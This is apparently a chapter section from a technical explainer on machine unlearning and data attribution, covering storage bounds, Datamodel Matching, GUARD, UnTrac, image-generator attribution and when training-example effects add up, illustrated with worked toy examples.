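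Now someone requests the deletion of one copy of point i. If there were two copies, the remaining one rules out the classifier that singles out i, so the algorithm never returns it. If there was only one, that classifier fits the remaining data as well as the classifier for the unused point. Because the proof shuffles the points at random, the algorithm can't distinguish i from the unused point, and it returns the classifier for i half the time. The answer therefore carries information about bit i. Since the request could concern any i, the algorithm must store enough information to hold the whole message, on the order of m bits.

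Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that ease of learning offers no protection. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is and determines roughly how many examples it takes to learn one. They construct a class with constant VC dimension for which unlearning still requires storage proportional to the dataset. They also look at two ways to reduce the storage:

- Each person keeps a small file, called a ticket, and returns it with the deletion request. For cutoffs on a line, the tickets and the central storage can both be short, but for some other classes nearly the whole dataset is still necessary.
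- The developer allows at most k deletions. For k = 1, it is enough to store every example whose removal alone would change the answer from no to yes. For classifiers that separate points in d dimensions with a flat boundary, the storage must grow at least as fast as d^(k−1). With d = 100 and k = 5, this is on the order of a hundred million bits, ignoring constants.

These results concern yes-or-no answers that can flip when a single example is removed. They rule out a compact deletion scheme that works for every learning task, but not one that assumes, as Gunn's does, that the output depends more gradually on the training weights.

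A developer who stores nothing except the model faces a limit of a different kind. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) gives a loss for which no such method can delete more than about

nεα / √(d log(1/δ))

examples without adding more than α to the model's expected loss on new data. With a million examples, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is roughly 300 deletions, up to a constant. Storing information about the training data raises the limit, but it also gives an intruder more to find. Lu and colleagues argue that a system is safer if it stores less, and for linear classification they give an exact method that trains on a selected part of the data.

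### From unlearning to prediction and back

We can apply any measurement φ to an unlearned model, so unlearning also yields predictions, and its guarantee limits their error. Suppose φ is the probability that the generator produces the artist's picture x, and that this probability averages 10 percent for a generator retrained without the artist's work. If the reference R is the retrained model and δ is negligible, the average probability for an unlearned generator is between 9.0 and 11.1 percent when ε = 0.1, and between 3.7 and 27 percent when ε = 1. If R is instead the result of applying U to the retrained model, the guarantee does not limit the retrained model's own probability, because the noise in U may have changed that probability completely.

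Even exact unlearning doesn't show how one particular run would have ended without the deleted data. In the one-step example with two possible starting points, retraining without one of the 4s ends at 1.75 or −0.75 with equal probability. An unlearner that returns one of these values at random is exact. But if the original run started at 2, the same run without the 4 would have ended at 1.75, so the unlearner is off by 2.5 half the time. Gunn's fixed-seed definition counts this difference as a prediction error.

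Conversely, a data deletion scheme can imitate an unlearned model. Whenever a user submits an image to a classifier, the server takes "the output on this image" as φ and returns the scheme's prediction of φ for a model trained without D. A text generator could do the same with its next-word probabilities. If the predictions are accurate, users get the retrained model's answers without anyone training that model.

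The server still holds the original parameters and auxiliary information that depends on D. It also needs D as an input to every prediction, so it has to keep a record of the data it is supposed to forget. With the four numbers, it would store the sum 8, the count 4 and a request to ignore two 4s. For a mean, it would be better to overwrite the sum and count with 0 and 2 and delete the request, but Gunn's definition doesn't require the stored information to allow such an update.

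A developer could also try to extract a clean model by using each parameter in turn as the measurement and assembling the predicted values. Gunn warns that his assumption about f doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of the parameters themselves, and small errors in many parameters could together make the model behave quite differently. Those errors would also depend on D, like the gradient left over after a Newton step, so the developer would need to bound them and add noise before certifying the assembled model.

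## Using attribution to unlearn, and unlearning to attribute

Predicting a retrained model's individual parameters is unreliable, but attribution methods can predict its outputs. To unlearn data, a developer can use these methods to estimate what the retrained model would output on a few thousand inputs, then fine-tune the existing model to reproduce those estimates. This reduction of unlearning to attribution works only if the estimates are accurate for the deletion set, and if a model that matches them on some inputs also behaves like the retrained model on the rest.

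The opposite reduction uses unlearning to attribute. Researchers unlearn part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The measurement is accurate if the unlearning is, but repeating it for every training example takes far too long. Researchers therefore unlearn the output they want to explain and check which training examples the model now handles worse. This shortcut also assumes that unlearning the output affects a training example as much as unlearning that example would affect the output.

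### The missing targets problem

Most unlearning methods for neural networks use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the deleted examples. They usually combine it with ordinary training on the retained data to preserve the model's other abilities. Training on the retained data alone is not enough, because it hardly changes the network's predictions on deleted examples it has already fitted.

It is hard to know when to stop, because the loss on a deleted example should rise only to the value it would have under the retrained model, and the developer doesn't know that value. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) calls this the missing targets problem.

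For the four numbers 0, 0, 4 and 4, the loss on a 4 is 4 at the trained mean of 2. Retraining without that 4 gives a mean of 4/3 and a loss of about 7.1 on the deleted number. Gradient ascent on the 4 alone pushes θ below 4/3 and then on without limit. Adding the loss on the other three numbers stops the drift, but in the wrong place. The combined objective is

θ² + θ² + (θ − 4)² − (θ − 4)²,

which has its minimum at 0. The developer has in effect given the deleted 4 a training weight of −1 instead of 0.

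No single stopping time would solve the problem, because each example has its own target. The loss on a deleted picture may not rise at all after retraining if the retained data contain many similar pictures. The loss on a retained picture may rise if the deletion removes the pictures most similar to it. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images while SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, ran on CIFAR-10. Different images came closest to their targets at different times, and many then overshot.

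For random deletions, we at least know how an unlearned model should perform on the deleted data on average. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a retrained model has the same expected loss and accuracy on randomly deleted examples as on new data, because it has seen neither. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, retrained models classified 94.8 percent of the deleted images and 94.4 percent of the test images correctly. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 20 percent on the deleted, retained and test images alike. Low accuracy on deleted data can therefore mean that a method has damaged the model.

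### Datamodel Matching

Georgiev and colleagues supply the missing targets by predicting them. They first considered an idealized version, called Oracle Matching, in which the developer can look up the retrained model's outputs but not its parameters. Datamodel Matching replaces these outputs with predictions from datamodels:

1. Draw a random sample of the retained data and add the deletion set D.
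2. For each example x in this combined set, compute the target

   h(x) = φ_x(θ) − Σ_{i∈D} β_i(x),

   where φ_x(θ) is the trained model's output on x, and β_i(x) is the coefficient of training example i in the datamodel for that output.
3. Fine-tune the model to minimize the squared difference between its outputs and the targets.

A classifier outputs a score for each class, and each score has its own datamodel. The calculation starts from the trained model's actual output, so it needs no intercept and keeps some of what is specific to that training run.

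For the four numbers, the datamodel fitted to pairs gives each 4 a coefficient of 1, so the target after deleting one 4 is 1 instead of 4/3. Fine-tuning then moves the model to 1. Matching therefore carries any error in the predictions into the unlearned model.

Correct targets also make training more stable. At the retrained mean of 4/3, the gradients of the loss on the remaining examples, 0, 0 and 4, are 8/3, 8/3 and −16/3. They sum to zero, but a step on any one of them moves θ away from 4/3. In matching, every example has the same target of 4/3, so every gradient is zero there and θ doesn't move.

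Georgiev and colleagues prove that Oracle Matching can converge faster than ordinary training on the retained data for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large parameters) with more parameters than examples. When each step uses randomly drawn examples, the squared error of Oracle Matching shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t, while that of ordinary training shrinks no faster than 1/t². But when each step used the full dataset and the penalty was strong, ordinary training was slightly faster.

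Their simulations also show that the fine-tuning set has to include the deleted examples. With 100 examples, 400 parameters and 5 deletions, matching on the retained examples alone made almost no progress, because the parameters had to move almost entirely in directions that those examples do not constrain.

### Comparing distributions of outputs

To judge the result, Georgiev and colleagues introduced a metric called KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. For a given input, they retrain 100 models without D and apply the unlearning method to 100 models trained on all the data. They record each model's correct-class margin and make a histogram of 20 bins for each group. If P_b and Q_b are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in bin b, then

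KLoM = Σ_b P_b log(P_b / Q_b).

The score is 0 if the histograms are identical. Empty bins count as 10⁻⁵, which limits the score to about 12. If half of the retrained models fall in one bin and half in another, while all the unlearned models fall in the first, the score is about 5. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile over images as well as the mean, because the mean can be low even if a method fails badly on a few images.

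The strongest existing test, U-LiRA, simulates an attacker who sees a model's output on an example and guesses whether the model unlearned that example or was never trained on it. Successful unlearning should reduce the attacker's accuracy to 50 percent, but a model that gives every image the same margin would also do this. In one experiment, gradient ascent with overly large steps brought the attacker's accuracy close to 50 percent while lowering validation accuracy by about 20 points. KLoM detects this failure because it compares the unlearned models' margins with those of retrained models, which are quite different.

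A low KLoM is much weaker than the (ε, δ) guarantee. KLoM measures one output at a time, so it could miss traces of D in the parameters or in how outputs vary together.

### Results on image classifiers

The experiments used ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. When the targets were the true outputs of retrained models, matching closely fit those outputs on deleted, retained and validation images, using less than 5 percent of the computation of full retraining. Retraining from scratch would have to run more than 60 percent of the way to do as well on the deleted images. A sample of about 4 percent of the training data was enough for the model to generalize to most other retained images.

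This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for these classifiers. A model that behaves much like the retrained one must exist near the original parameters, and fine-tuning can find it. Replacing the true outputs with datamodel predictions made the results only slightly worse. Datamodel Matching outperformed all the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison, and those methods often did worse than leaving the model unchanged.

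It also kept the models accurate. On CIFAR-10, they classified 89.5 to 89.9 percent of images correctly after unlearning, compared with 88.3 to 88.5 percent for retrained models. With gradient ascent, accuracy fell to 10.9 percent for one deletion set, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

Errors remained for a minority of images and were largest on the retained data. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly reverses the overfitting from the original training. A retrained model would also have overfitted the retained images, so a model that has lost some of this overfitting doesn't match it.

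Three of the nine CIFAR-10 deletion sets were random, and the other six consisted of 10 to 500 related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Georgiev and colleagues found these groups from the principal components of the datamodel coefficients, which are the main patterns in how training images affect one another. The groups are more realistic than random sets, but they may favour the method because datamodels had already identified their images as related. The two non-random sets in Living-17 avoid this problem because each came from a single original ImageNet class.

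Whether the predictions need all the coefficients depends on whether the deleted images are related. In the datamodel for a training image, the largest coefficient usually belongs to the image itself. This self-influence measures how much the model's output on an image depends on having trained on it. For random deletion sets, subtracting only the self-influence worked as well as subtracting all the coefficients, because two random images are largely unrelated. For related images, it was clearly worse, even after rescaling the self-influence.

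The same thing happens in the example with four numbers. If both 4s are deleted, a prediction from self-influence alone subtracts each deleted number's own coefficient from the output on that number, and leaves the outputs on the other numbers unchanged. The resulting targets are 1 on the 4s and 2 on the 0s, but the retrained model outputs 0 everywhere. An evaluation that used only random deletions would not have revealed this error.

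### The cost of the predictions

The 5 percent figure leaves out the computation used to fit the datamodels. In the main experiments, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the data. They treat this as one-time computation to be spread over many deletion requests, as is standard in the unlearning literature. But if training time is proportional to the amount of data, 20,000 half-size runs take as much computation as 10,000 full ones. Since each request saves slightly less than one full retraining run, the developer would have to handle more than 10,000 requests before the method saved computation overall.

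Fewer networks may be enough, since Georgiev and colleagues fitted datamodels to between 1,000 and 40,000 networks and found that 1,000 gave effective unlearning. That lowers the break-even point to just over 500 requests. With more networks, the linear datamodeling score continued to improve, but KLoM began to level off. They suggest this is because the score is measured on random halves of the data, whereas unlearning requires predictions for the deletion of small sets of related examples.

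Even 500 requests may be too many for one set of datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests and expect repeated unlearning could change the model enough that the datamodels need recalibrating.

Faster attribution methods reduce the initial computation. TRAK required a thousandth of the computation of the fitted datamodels. The models unlearned with it imitated retrained ones less accurately, but still better than those from earlier methods. A more accurate attribution method can be a worse choice. Matching on 4 percent of CIFAR-10 requires targets for ten class scores on each of 2,000 images. To predict them, MAGIC, the exact derivative method, would need about 20,000 backward passes, each taking several times as long as training the model, so retraining would take far less computation.

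The problem is even larger for a language model, which produces a score for every possible next token. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need further techniques just to handle all of ImageNet's classes.

### Influence as a change to the images

A developer can also use attribution for unlearning by slightly altering some of the training images. An ordinary training step on the altered images may then move the parameters in the direction that an influence function estimates for the deletion. In the September 2026 study, Wu and colleagues tested this idea with Deep Perturbation Learning, a method originally designed to improve ordinary training.

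Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on the deletion set. The method first computes v = H⁻¹g_D, the direction of the desired movement. It then changes each image x in the direction

∇_x ⟨∇_θℓ(x), −v⟩,

which makes the gradient on the image point more towards −v. Training steps go against the gradient, so the parameters then move more towards v. The argument holds for one small step, and Wu and colleagues stress that it says nothing about accuracy or membership tests after many steps.

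Before running their comparisons, Wu and colleagues checked the public implementation and found two errors. The code computed the changes on randomly cropped and flipped images but applied them to the originals, so a change meant for one pixel could land on another. The accompanying label changes were so small that rounding removed them. They corrected the image changes and left out the label changes in the later comparisons.

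They then deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and tested the method in three roles, with success criteria fixed in advance and three pairs of random seeds:

| Role | Compared with | Seeds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning on its own | the same updates on unchanged images | 0 of 3 |
| Preserving accuracy during unlearning | ordinary training on retained data | 1 of 3 |
| Starting point for adversarial unlearning | two simpler starting points | 0 of 3 |

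The best model from the first role, chosen with hindsight, still classified every deleted image correctly, whereas the retrained model got 94.6 percent right. In the third role, the method was meant to speed up an algorithm that unlearns with adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a classifier. Computing the influence direction took 47 to 63 seconds, which was more time than the better starting point saved.

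The results are strong evidence against this method for random deletions, but they don't undermine Datamodel Matching. Changing the images requires a chain of approximations, from the deletion to a parameter direction, then to pixel changes, and then to their effect over many training steps. Datamodel Matching specifies the desired outputs and finds the parameters by ordinary optimization. Wu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to random deletions, so influence-based changes might still work when the deleted images are related.

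### Weighting the deletions in language models

Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, use attribution in language models for a more modest purpose. They keep gradient ascent or a similar method but vary how strongly it acts on each deleted example. Some deleted texts have much in common with the retained data, so raising the loss on them does more damage elsewhere. GUARD measures this overlap with an inner product,

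a_i = ḡ_R · g_i,

where g_i is the loss gradient of deleted example i, and ḡ_R is the average gradient of the retained data. It then gives the example the weight

ω_i = |D| · e^(−a_i/τ) / Σ_{j∈D} e^(−a_j/τ).

The weights average 1, so the overall strength of unlearning stays roughly the same, but high-scoring examples get less of it. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. The scores require no Hessian or retraining, and the developer computes them only once.

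If the model is at an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the average retained gradient points directly away from the average deleted gradient. The score then depends only on how a deleted example relates to the rest of D, and the examples most typical of D get the largest weights. Fine-tuning rarely ends exactly at a minimum, but near one the score may carry less information about the retained data than its formula suggests.

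Niu and colleagues tested GUARD on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about fictitious authors. When plain gradient ascent was used to delete a tenth of the data, the model's answers to questions about the retained data scored 0.18 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. Adding GUARD raised the score to 22.4, a large improvement over a barely functioning model, but most of the overlap was still missing.

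GUARD also helped NPO, a more stable method than gradient ascent. Adding GUARD cut NPO's score on one measure of how much retained performance is sacrificed from 31.7 to 14.3. Computing the weights from only 20 percent of the retained data gave 17.8. On MUSE, a second benchmark, the combination preserved more knowledge than a common alternative, but its privacy leakage score was 13.7 points worse than the best existing method's.

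GUARD's scores determine how strongly to unlearn each example relative to the others. They don't predict what the retrained model's loss would be, so GUARD doesn't solve the missing targets problem. It is a way to limit the side effects of unlearning, and good retention alone can't show that the resulting model resembles a retrained one.

### Unlearning a dataset to measure its influence

Unlearning can also be used for attribution, again with an imperfect method. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) proposes UnTrac, which unlearns a whole training dataset by gradient ascent and measures how much the loss on a test dataset rises. A large rise suggests that the model relied on the unlearned data. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so the size of the rise depends on how long it runs. The results are useful for comparing datasets,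 but they do not estimate the loss of a model retrained without the data.

Isonuma and Titov tested whether UnTrac measures the influence of a dataset's task or only of its answer format. They fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters on four small synthetic datasets. Two had the same task as the test data and two had a different one, and in each pair only one dataset used the test data's answer format. Retraining without each dataset showed that the task mattered more than the format. UnTrac's estimates matched this result, while the existing attribution methods often overestimated the influence of a shared format or underestimated that of a relevant task.

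In a second experiment, they pretrained a model with 125 million parameters on eight text collections and estimated which ones contributed to toxic text, biased text and false answers. The table shows the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining without each collection. In each cell, the first number is for collections of equal size and the second for collections of different sizes.

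| Method | Toxic text | Biased text | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.81 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 / −0.19 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.08 |
| Influence function | −0.07 / −0.34 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.25 / −0.36 |

UnTrac's correlations are all positive, which is not true of the older methods, but they are based on only eight collections. Isonuma and Titov note that such correlations can't be statistically significant, so they averaged the results over several parts of each test dataset. That reduces noise from the choice of test examples but doesn't increase the number of collections. They also chose their settings on the toxic text, so the other two columns are a fairer test.

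Their comparison keeps the number of training steps fixed, so the retrained model sees more of the other collections in place of the missing one. This suits questions about the type of data, but it differs from the data deletion problem, in which the rest of the training procedure stays the same.

### When influence is the same in both directions

UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for each training dataset. UnTrac-Inv, the variant in the table, needs only one. It unlearns the test dataset and measures how much the loss on each training dataset rises. The justification is a symmetry between the two directions. A step of size η that raises the loss on example z changes the loss on example z′ by approximately

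η ∇ℓ_z · ∇ℓ_{z′}.

Exchanging z and z′ leaves this expression unchanged. The same is true if the step includes an inverse Hessian, because the Hessian is symmetric.

The symmetry holds only to first order. Suppose a model θ is the mean of the training numbers 0, 0, 4 and 4, and we want to know how they affect its loss, measured as squared error, on a new value, 3. Unlearning one of the 4s with a gradient ascent step of size 1/8 moves θ from 2 to 1.5 and raises the loss on the 3 by 1.25. Unlearning the 3 instead, with the same step size, moves θ from 2 to 1.75 and raises the loss on each 4 by 1.06. The first-order estimate is 1 in both cases. Retraining without one of the 4s would raise the loss on the 3 by 1.78.

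The discrepancy arises because each direction depends on the curvature of a different loss. This discrepancy can make an irrelevant example look influential. If we add a fifth number, 2, to the training data, the mean is still 2, so deleting the new number would have no effect. But unlearning the 3 with a step of 1/10 moves θ to 1.8 and raises the loss on the 2 from 0 to 0.04, so the 2 gets a positive score.

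Longer runs make the problem worse, because after the first step the two directions compute their gradients at different parameters. Isonuma and Titov predicted that UnTrac-Inv would work best with few steps and large batches, and their results matched. With batches of 256 examples, its accuracy improved for several steps and then declined, while with single examples it was poor throughout.

The symmetry is simplest for plain gradient steps, but these gave slightly negative correlations on the toxic text in both directions. Good results required an optimizer such as Adam, which breaks the exact symmetry because it rescales each step using the gradients of the data being unlearned. The first-order argument explains why the two directions are related, but the evidence that UnTrac-Inv works is largely empirical.

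### Unlearning a generated image

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the same exchange to the artist's problem. The method unlearns a generated picture and then finds the training images whose loss rises most. The generated picture was never in the training set, so no retrained model can serve as the target for the unlearning step. That step changes the picture's training weight from 0 to −1.

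Simply raising the loss on the picture would damage the whole model. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize changes in parameters that matter for the training data, using the Fisher information F, which approximates the Hessian. With N training images, one update is

θ ← θ + (α/N) F⁻¹∇ℓ_x(θ),

where x is the generated picture and α sets the size of the step. They also restrict the update to a small group of parameters that link words to parts of the image. For a very small step, the resulting scores reduce to influence functions. The practical differences are that the method can take larger or repeated steps, and that it measures the new loss on each training image directly.

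Wang and colleagues tested the method by retraining, which few studies of image generators do. Their model was trained on 118,287 images from MS-COCO. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images with the highest scores, trained a new model from scratch and measured how much the loss on the picture rose. The table gives the average rise in loss, in thousandths.

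| How the removed images were chosen | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning the picture | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

Removing random images raised the loss by 3.5 however many were removed, so retraining itself accounts for that much of every result and the choice of images accounts for the rest. Unlearning did best, but its lead over D-TRAK, a version of TRAK with a different loss, was within the margin of error. D-TRAK did better on another test, which measured the pixel-by-pixel change in the picture when the retrained model generated it again from the same random noise. Unlearning without the penalty did no better than random choice, so the method depends on limiting damage to the rest of the model.

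A benchmark closer to the artist's case used 20 large models fine-tuned on a few known pictures. The task was to find those pictures among 100,000 others. The method matched specialized image-comparison tools when the pictures showed a particular object and clearly beat them when the pictures shared an artist's style.

Wang and colleagues report that unlearning a picture takes two minutes, but measuring the loss on every training image takes 20 hours. Training the MS-COCO model from scratch takes 16 hours. An artist who already knows which works to ask about would get a better answer sooner if the developer retrained the model without them. The method is useful when nobody knows which of the 118,287 training images to suspect, because testing them one at a time would require a separate training run for each.

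The search also assumes that the most influential group consists of the images with the highest individual scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may miss interactions between images. In the example of the four numbers, retraining without one 4 raises the loss on the value 3 by 1.78, while retraining without both raises it by 8, so adding a fixed score for each 4 cannot give both results.

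## When the effects of training examples add up

Predicting the effect of deleting a group by adding up one score per example is the most common shortcut in data attribution. The assumption behind it is additivity: deleting a set has the same effect as the sum of separate effects, one for each member. Formally, there must be fixed numbers c_1, …, c_n such that

f(**1** − **1**_D) = f(**1**) − Σ_{i∈D} c_i

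for every deletion set D. Equivalently, example i changes the output by the same amount, c_i, whatever else is in the training set.

Influence functions and linear datamodels both predict with this formula and differ only in their choice of c_i. For an influence function, c_i is the derivative ∂f/∂w_i at the full training set, and for a datamodel it is the regression coefficient β_i. A third choice is the leave-one-out effect, which makes the formula exact when only one example is deleted. All three would agree if f were linear in the example weights w_i.

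The sum of the leave-one-out effects can differ from the effect of deleting the same examples together. For the mean of 0, 0, 4 and 4, the leave-one-out effects of the two 4s add up to −4/3, but deleting both changes the mean by −2. The two quantities agree for a 0 and a 4, because the separate effects of +2/3 and −2/3 add up to zero and the mean of the remaining 0 and 4 is still 2.

The same contrast appears in larger datasets. If someone deletes d of n numbers, the mean changes by minus the sum of their deviations from it, divided by n − d. The influence function divides by n instead, so its estimate is 1 − d/n times the true change. Suppose half of a thousand numbers are 0 and half are 4. Deleting a hundred 4s lowers the mean by 0.222, and the influence function predicts 0.2. Deleting a hundred numbers at random typically moves the mean by only about 0.02, because the deviations largely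 cancel, and the error is about 0.002. The relative error is 10 percent in both cases, but the absolute error is about ten times as large when the deleted numbers are all 4s.

### Two duplicates

Duplicates violate additivity more severely. Suppose two training examples are copies of each other. The trained model classifies a test image correctly (f = 1) if at least one copy was present and incorrectly (f = 0) otherwise. For weights of 0 or 1, this means

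f(w) = w_1 + w_2 − w_1w_2.

When a model needs only one of two identical training examples, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are 0, and so is their sum. Deleting both copies lowers the measured output by 1. If an artist's picture appears twice in the training data, a developer could truthfully say of each copy that the model didn't need it, even though the model needed the picture.

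A linear datamodel does better on this example. If each copy independently stays in the training set with probability 1/2, the four possible subsets are equally likely, and the least-squares fit has an intercept of 1/4 and a weight of 1/2 for each copy.

| Copies kept | True output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 5/4 |
| one | 1 | 3/4 |
| none | 0 | 1/4 |

Every prediction is off by 1/4, which gives a mean squared error of 1/16. The variance of f is 3/16, so the fit explains two thirds of it. The fit correctly predicts that f drops by 1 when both copies are deleted. It also predicts a drop of 1/2 when one copy is deleted, but f does not change in that case.

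The fit gives the correct answer for deleting both copies only because there are exactly two. With ten copies, the coefficient of each one is the chance that the other nine are all missing, which is 1/512. The fit therefore predicts that deleting all ten would lower f by about 0.02, when it would actually lower f by 1. Only one subset in 1,024 lacks all ten copies, so the fit's mean squared error over random subsets is below 0.001, and this datamodel would appear nearly perfect in a test on random subsets.

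### The error of the best linear datamodel

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) derives exactly how well a linear datamodel can predict the results of training on random subsets. The method splits a function of the training subset into simple components, much as a sound, which is a function of time, can be split into pure tones.

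For random halves of the data, let s_i be +1 if example i is present and −1 if it is absent. Each set S of examples gets a basis function, which is the product of s_i over the members of S. The product of two different basis functions averages to zero over random subsets, so the basis functions behave like perpendicular axes. Any f has exactly one expansion

f = Σ_S f̂_S ∏_{i∈S} s_i,

where the coefficient f̂_S is the average of f times the basis function for S. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. The degree-one terms, with one example each, give the separate effects, and terms of higher degree describe interactions. For the two duplicates, the expansion is

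f = 3/4 + s_1/4 + s_2/4 − s_1s_2/4.

A linear datamodel can represent only the constant and the degree-one terms. Because the axes are perpendicular, the best linear fit keeps those terms unchanged and drops the rest. Dropping −s_1s_2/4 and substituting s_i = 2w_i − 1 gives 1/4 + w_1/2 + w_2/2, the same fit as before. The mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, which here is (1/4)² = 1/16.

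The argument also works if each example is kept with some other probability α, provided we replace s_i with (w_i − α)/√(α(1 − α)). Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best datamodel coefficient β_i always equals the average effect of adding example i to a random subset of the others. They also show that the L1 penalty moves every degree-one coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero.

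For the two duplicates, the average effect of adding one copy is the chance that the other is absent, 1 − α. This is 1/2 for random halves but 0.1 when each subset keeps 90 percent of the data. At 90 percent, the linear fit explains only 18 percent of the variance and predicts a loss of 0.2 for deleting both copies. As α approaches 1, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects, which is the same problem as with the planes against a blue sky.

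### Estimating the error without fitting a datamodel

Saunshi and colleagues can also estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without computing its coefficients, using a quantity called noise stability. They draw a random subset of the training examples, then make a second subset by keeping each example's status (included or excluded) with probability ρ and redrawing it at random otherwise. They train a model on each subset and multiply the two outputs. The noise stability h(ρ) is the average of this product over many pairs of subsets.

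Each example in a term of the expansion contributes one factor of ρ to this average, so

h(ρ) = B_0 + B_1ρ + B_2ρ² + …,

where B_r is the sum of the squared coefficients of degree r. The error of the best linear datamodel is everything from B_2 onwards, which equals h(1) − B_0 − B_1. One therefore measures h at a few values of ρ, fits a low-degree polynomial, reads off B_0 and B_1, and subtracts them from h(1).

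For the duplicates, h(0) is 0.5625, h(1/2) is about 0.6406 and h(1) is 0.75. The parabola through these points has B_1 = 0.125 and B_2 = 0.0625. B_2 is 1/16, the error found above.

The method needs on the order of 1/ε³ training runs to estimate with an error of at most ε, regardless of the number of training examples, n. Ordinary regression may need on the order of n/ε². With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the method needs 1,000 runs and regression 5 million, although regression would need fewer if the datamodel were sparse. The method estimates only how good the best linear datamodel would be, and doesn't produce the datamodel or identify which examples interact.

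Saunshi and colleagues applied it to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using 36,000 networks trained on random halves of 10,000 images. The estimated error was below 10 percent for almost half of the test images. However, this is a percentage of the average of f², which includes the constant term, not of the variance. For the two duplicates, the error measured this way would be about 8 percent, although the linear fit misses a third of the variance.

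The choice of denominator matters most for images that nearly every network classifies confidently. Their average margin is large, so even a predictor that ignored the training subset would have a small relative error. The linear fit was best for these images and much worse for those near the decision boundary, which may be partly because dividing by a larger margin makes the relative error smaller.

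### Why random deletions are easier

The usual defence of additivity is that it holds well for random subsets, and noise stability gives a reason to expect this. Two large random subsets that share many examples should produce models that behave similarly on a test image. Noise stability is then close to its maximum, so interactions between examples can have only a small effect. Saunshi and colleagues offer this as intuition about test performance rather than a theorem about neural networks. It is consistent with MAGIC's high scores after small random deletions.

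Gunn accepts that the error should be limited for random changes, but it can be much larger when the deleted set D consists of closely related examples. If each example is kept independently with probability α, a random subset omits all of D with probability (1 − α)^|D|. A predictor with mean squared error B over all subsets could therefore have a mean squared error as large as B/(1 − α)^|D| on the subsets that omit D.

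If each random subset contains half the training data, the typical error after deleting 20 related pictures could be about a thousand times the typical error over all subsets. For the artist's 200 pictures, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, so a low average error over random subsets gives no useful guarantee about the error after the deletion. Saunshi and colleagues prove a bound with the same exponential factor for the effect of deleting a group from a random subset.

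An upper bound doesn't show that errors this large occur, but they also give an example in which the true effect greatly exceeds the sum. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly only if its training data includes more than half of a set of related images. If α is above 1/2, almost every random subset contains enough of them, so removing one more rarely changes the result. The average effect of deleting a fixed share of the set then exceeds the sum of the separate effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number deleted.

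Some of this comes from the choice of measurement. A probability can't rise above 1, so once the model is confident, further examples barely raise it. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), have no upper limit. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are 6 when the model is trained on all the data, and each of ten pictures contributes 1 to that total. Deleting one picture lowers the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9933, so adding up ten such changes predicts a loss of 0.04. Deleting all ten actually lowers the log-odds to −4 and the probability to 0.018, a loss of 0.98.

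A developer who added the effects in log-odds and then converted the result into a probability would get the right answer. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why datamodels work as well as they do, since Ilyas and colleagues fitted them to margins rather than probabilities. But changing the scale can't solve the problem with the duplicates. The model's output is the same with one copy as with two and different with none, so on any scale that gives different outputs different values, the whole effect would still appear only when the second copy is removed.

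### Evidence from related groups

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested additive predictions on groups chosen to make those predictions fail. They trained regularized logistic regression on five datasets, for tasks such as detecting spam, predicting hospital readmission and recognizing digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, and others combined the examples with the largest influence on one test point. They retrained without each group and compared the results with the summed influences.

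The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The absolute errors were often large, and the influence function usually underestimated the effect of a group, except when removing the group was predicted to lower the loss on a test point. Influence estimates for the mean are similar. They are always too small by a factor of 1 − d/n, but they rank groups of equal size perfectly.

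The underestimate comes mostly from using the original Hessian, which still includes the deleted examples. The one-step Newton estimate, which uses a Hessian computed without them, closely matched retraining on most of the datasets Koh and colleagues checked.

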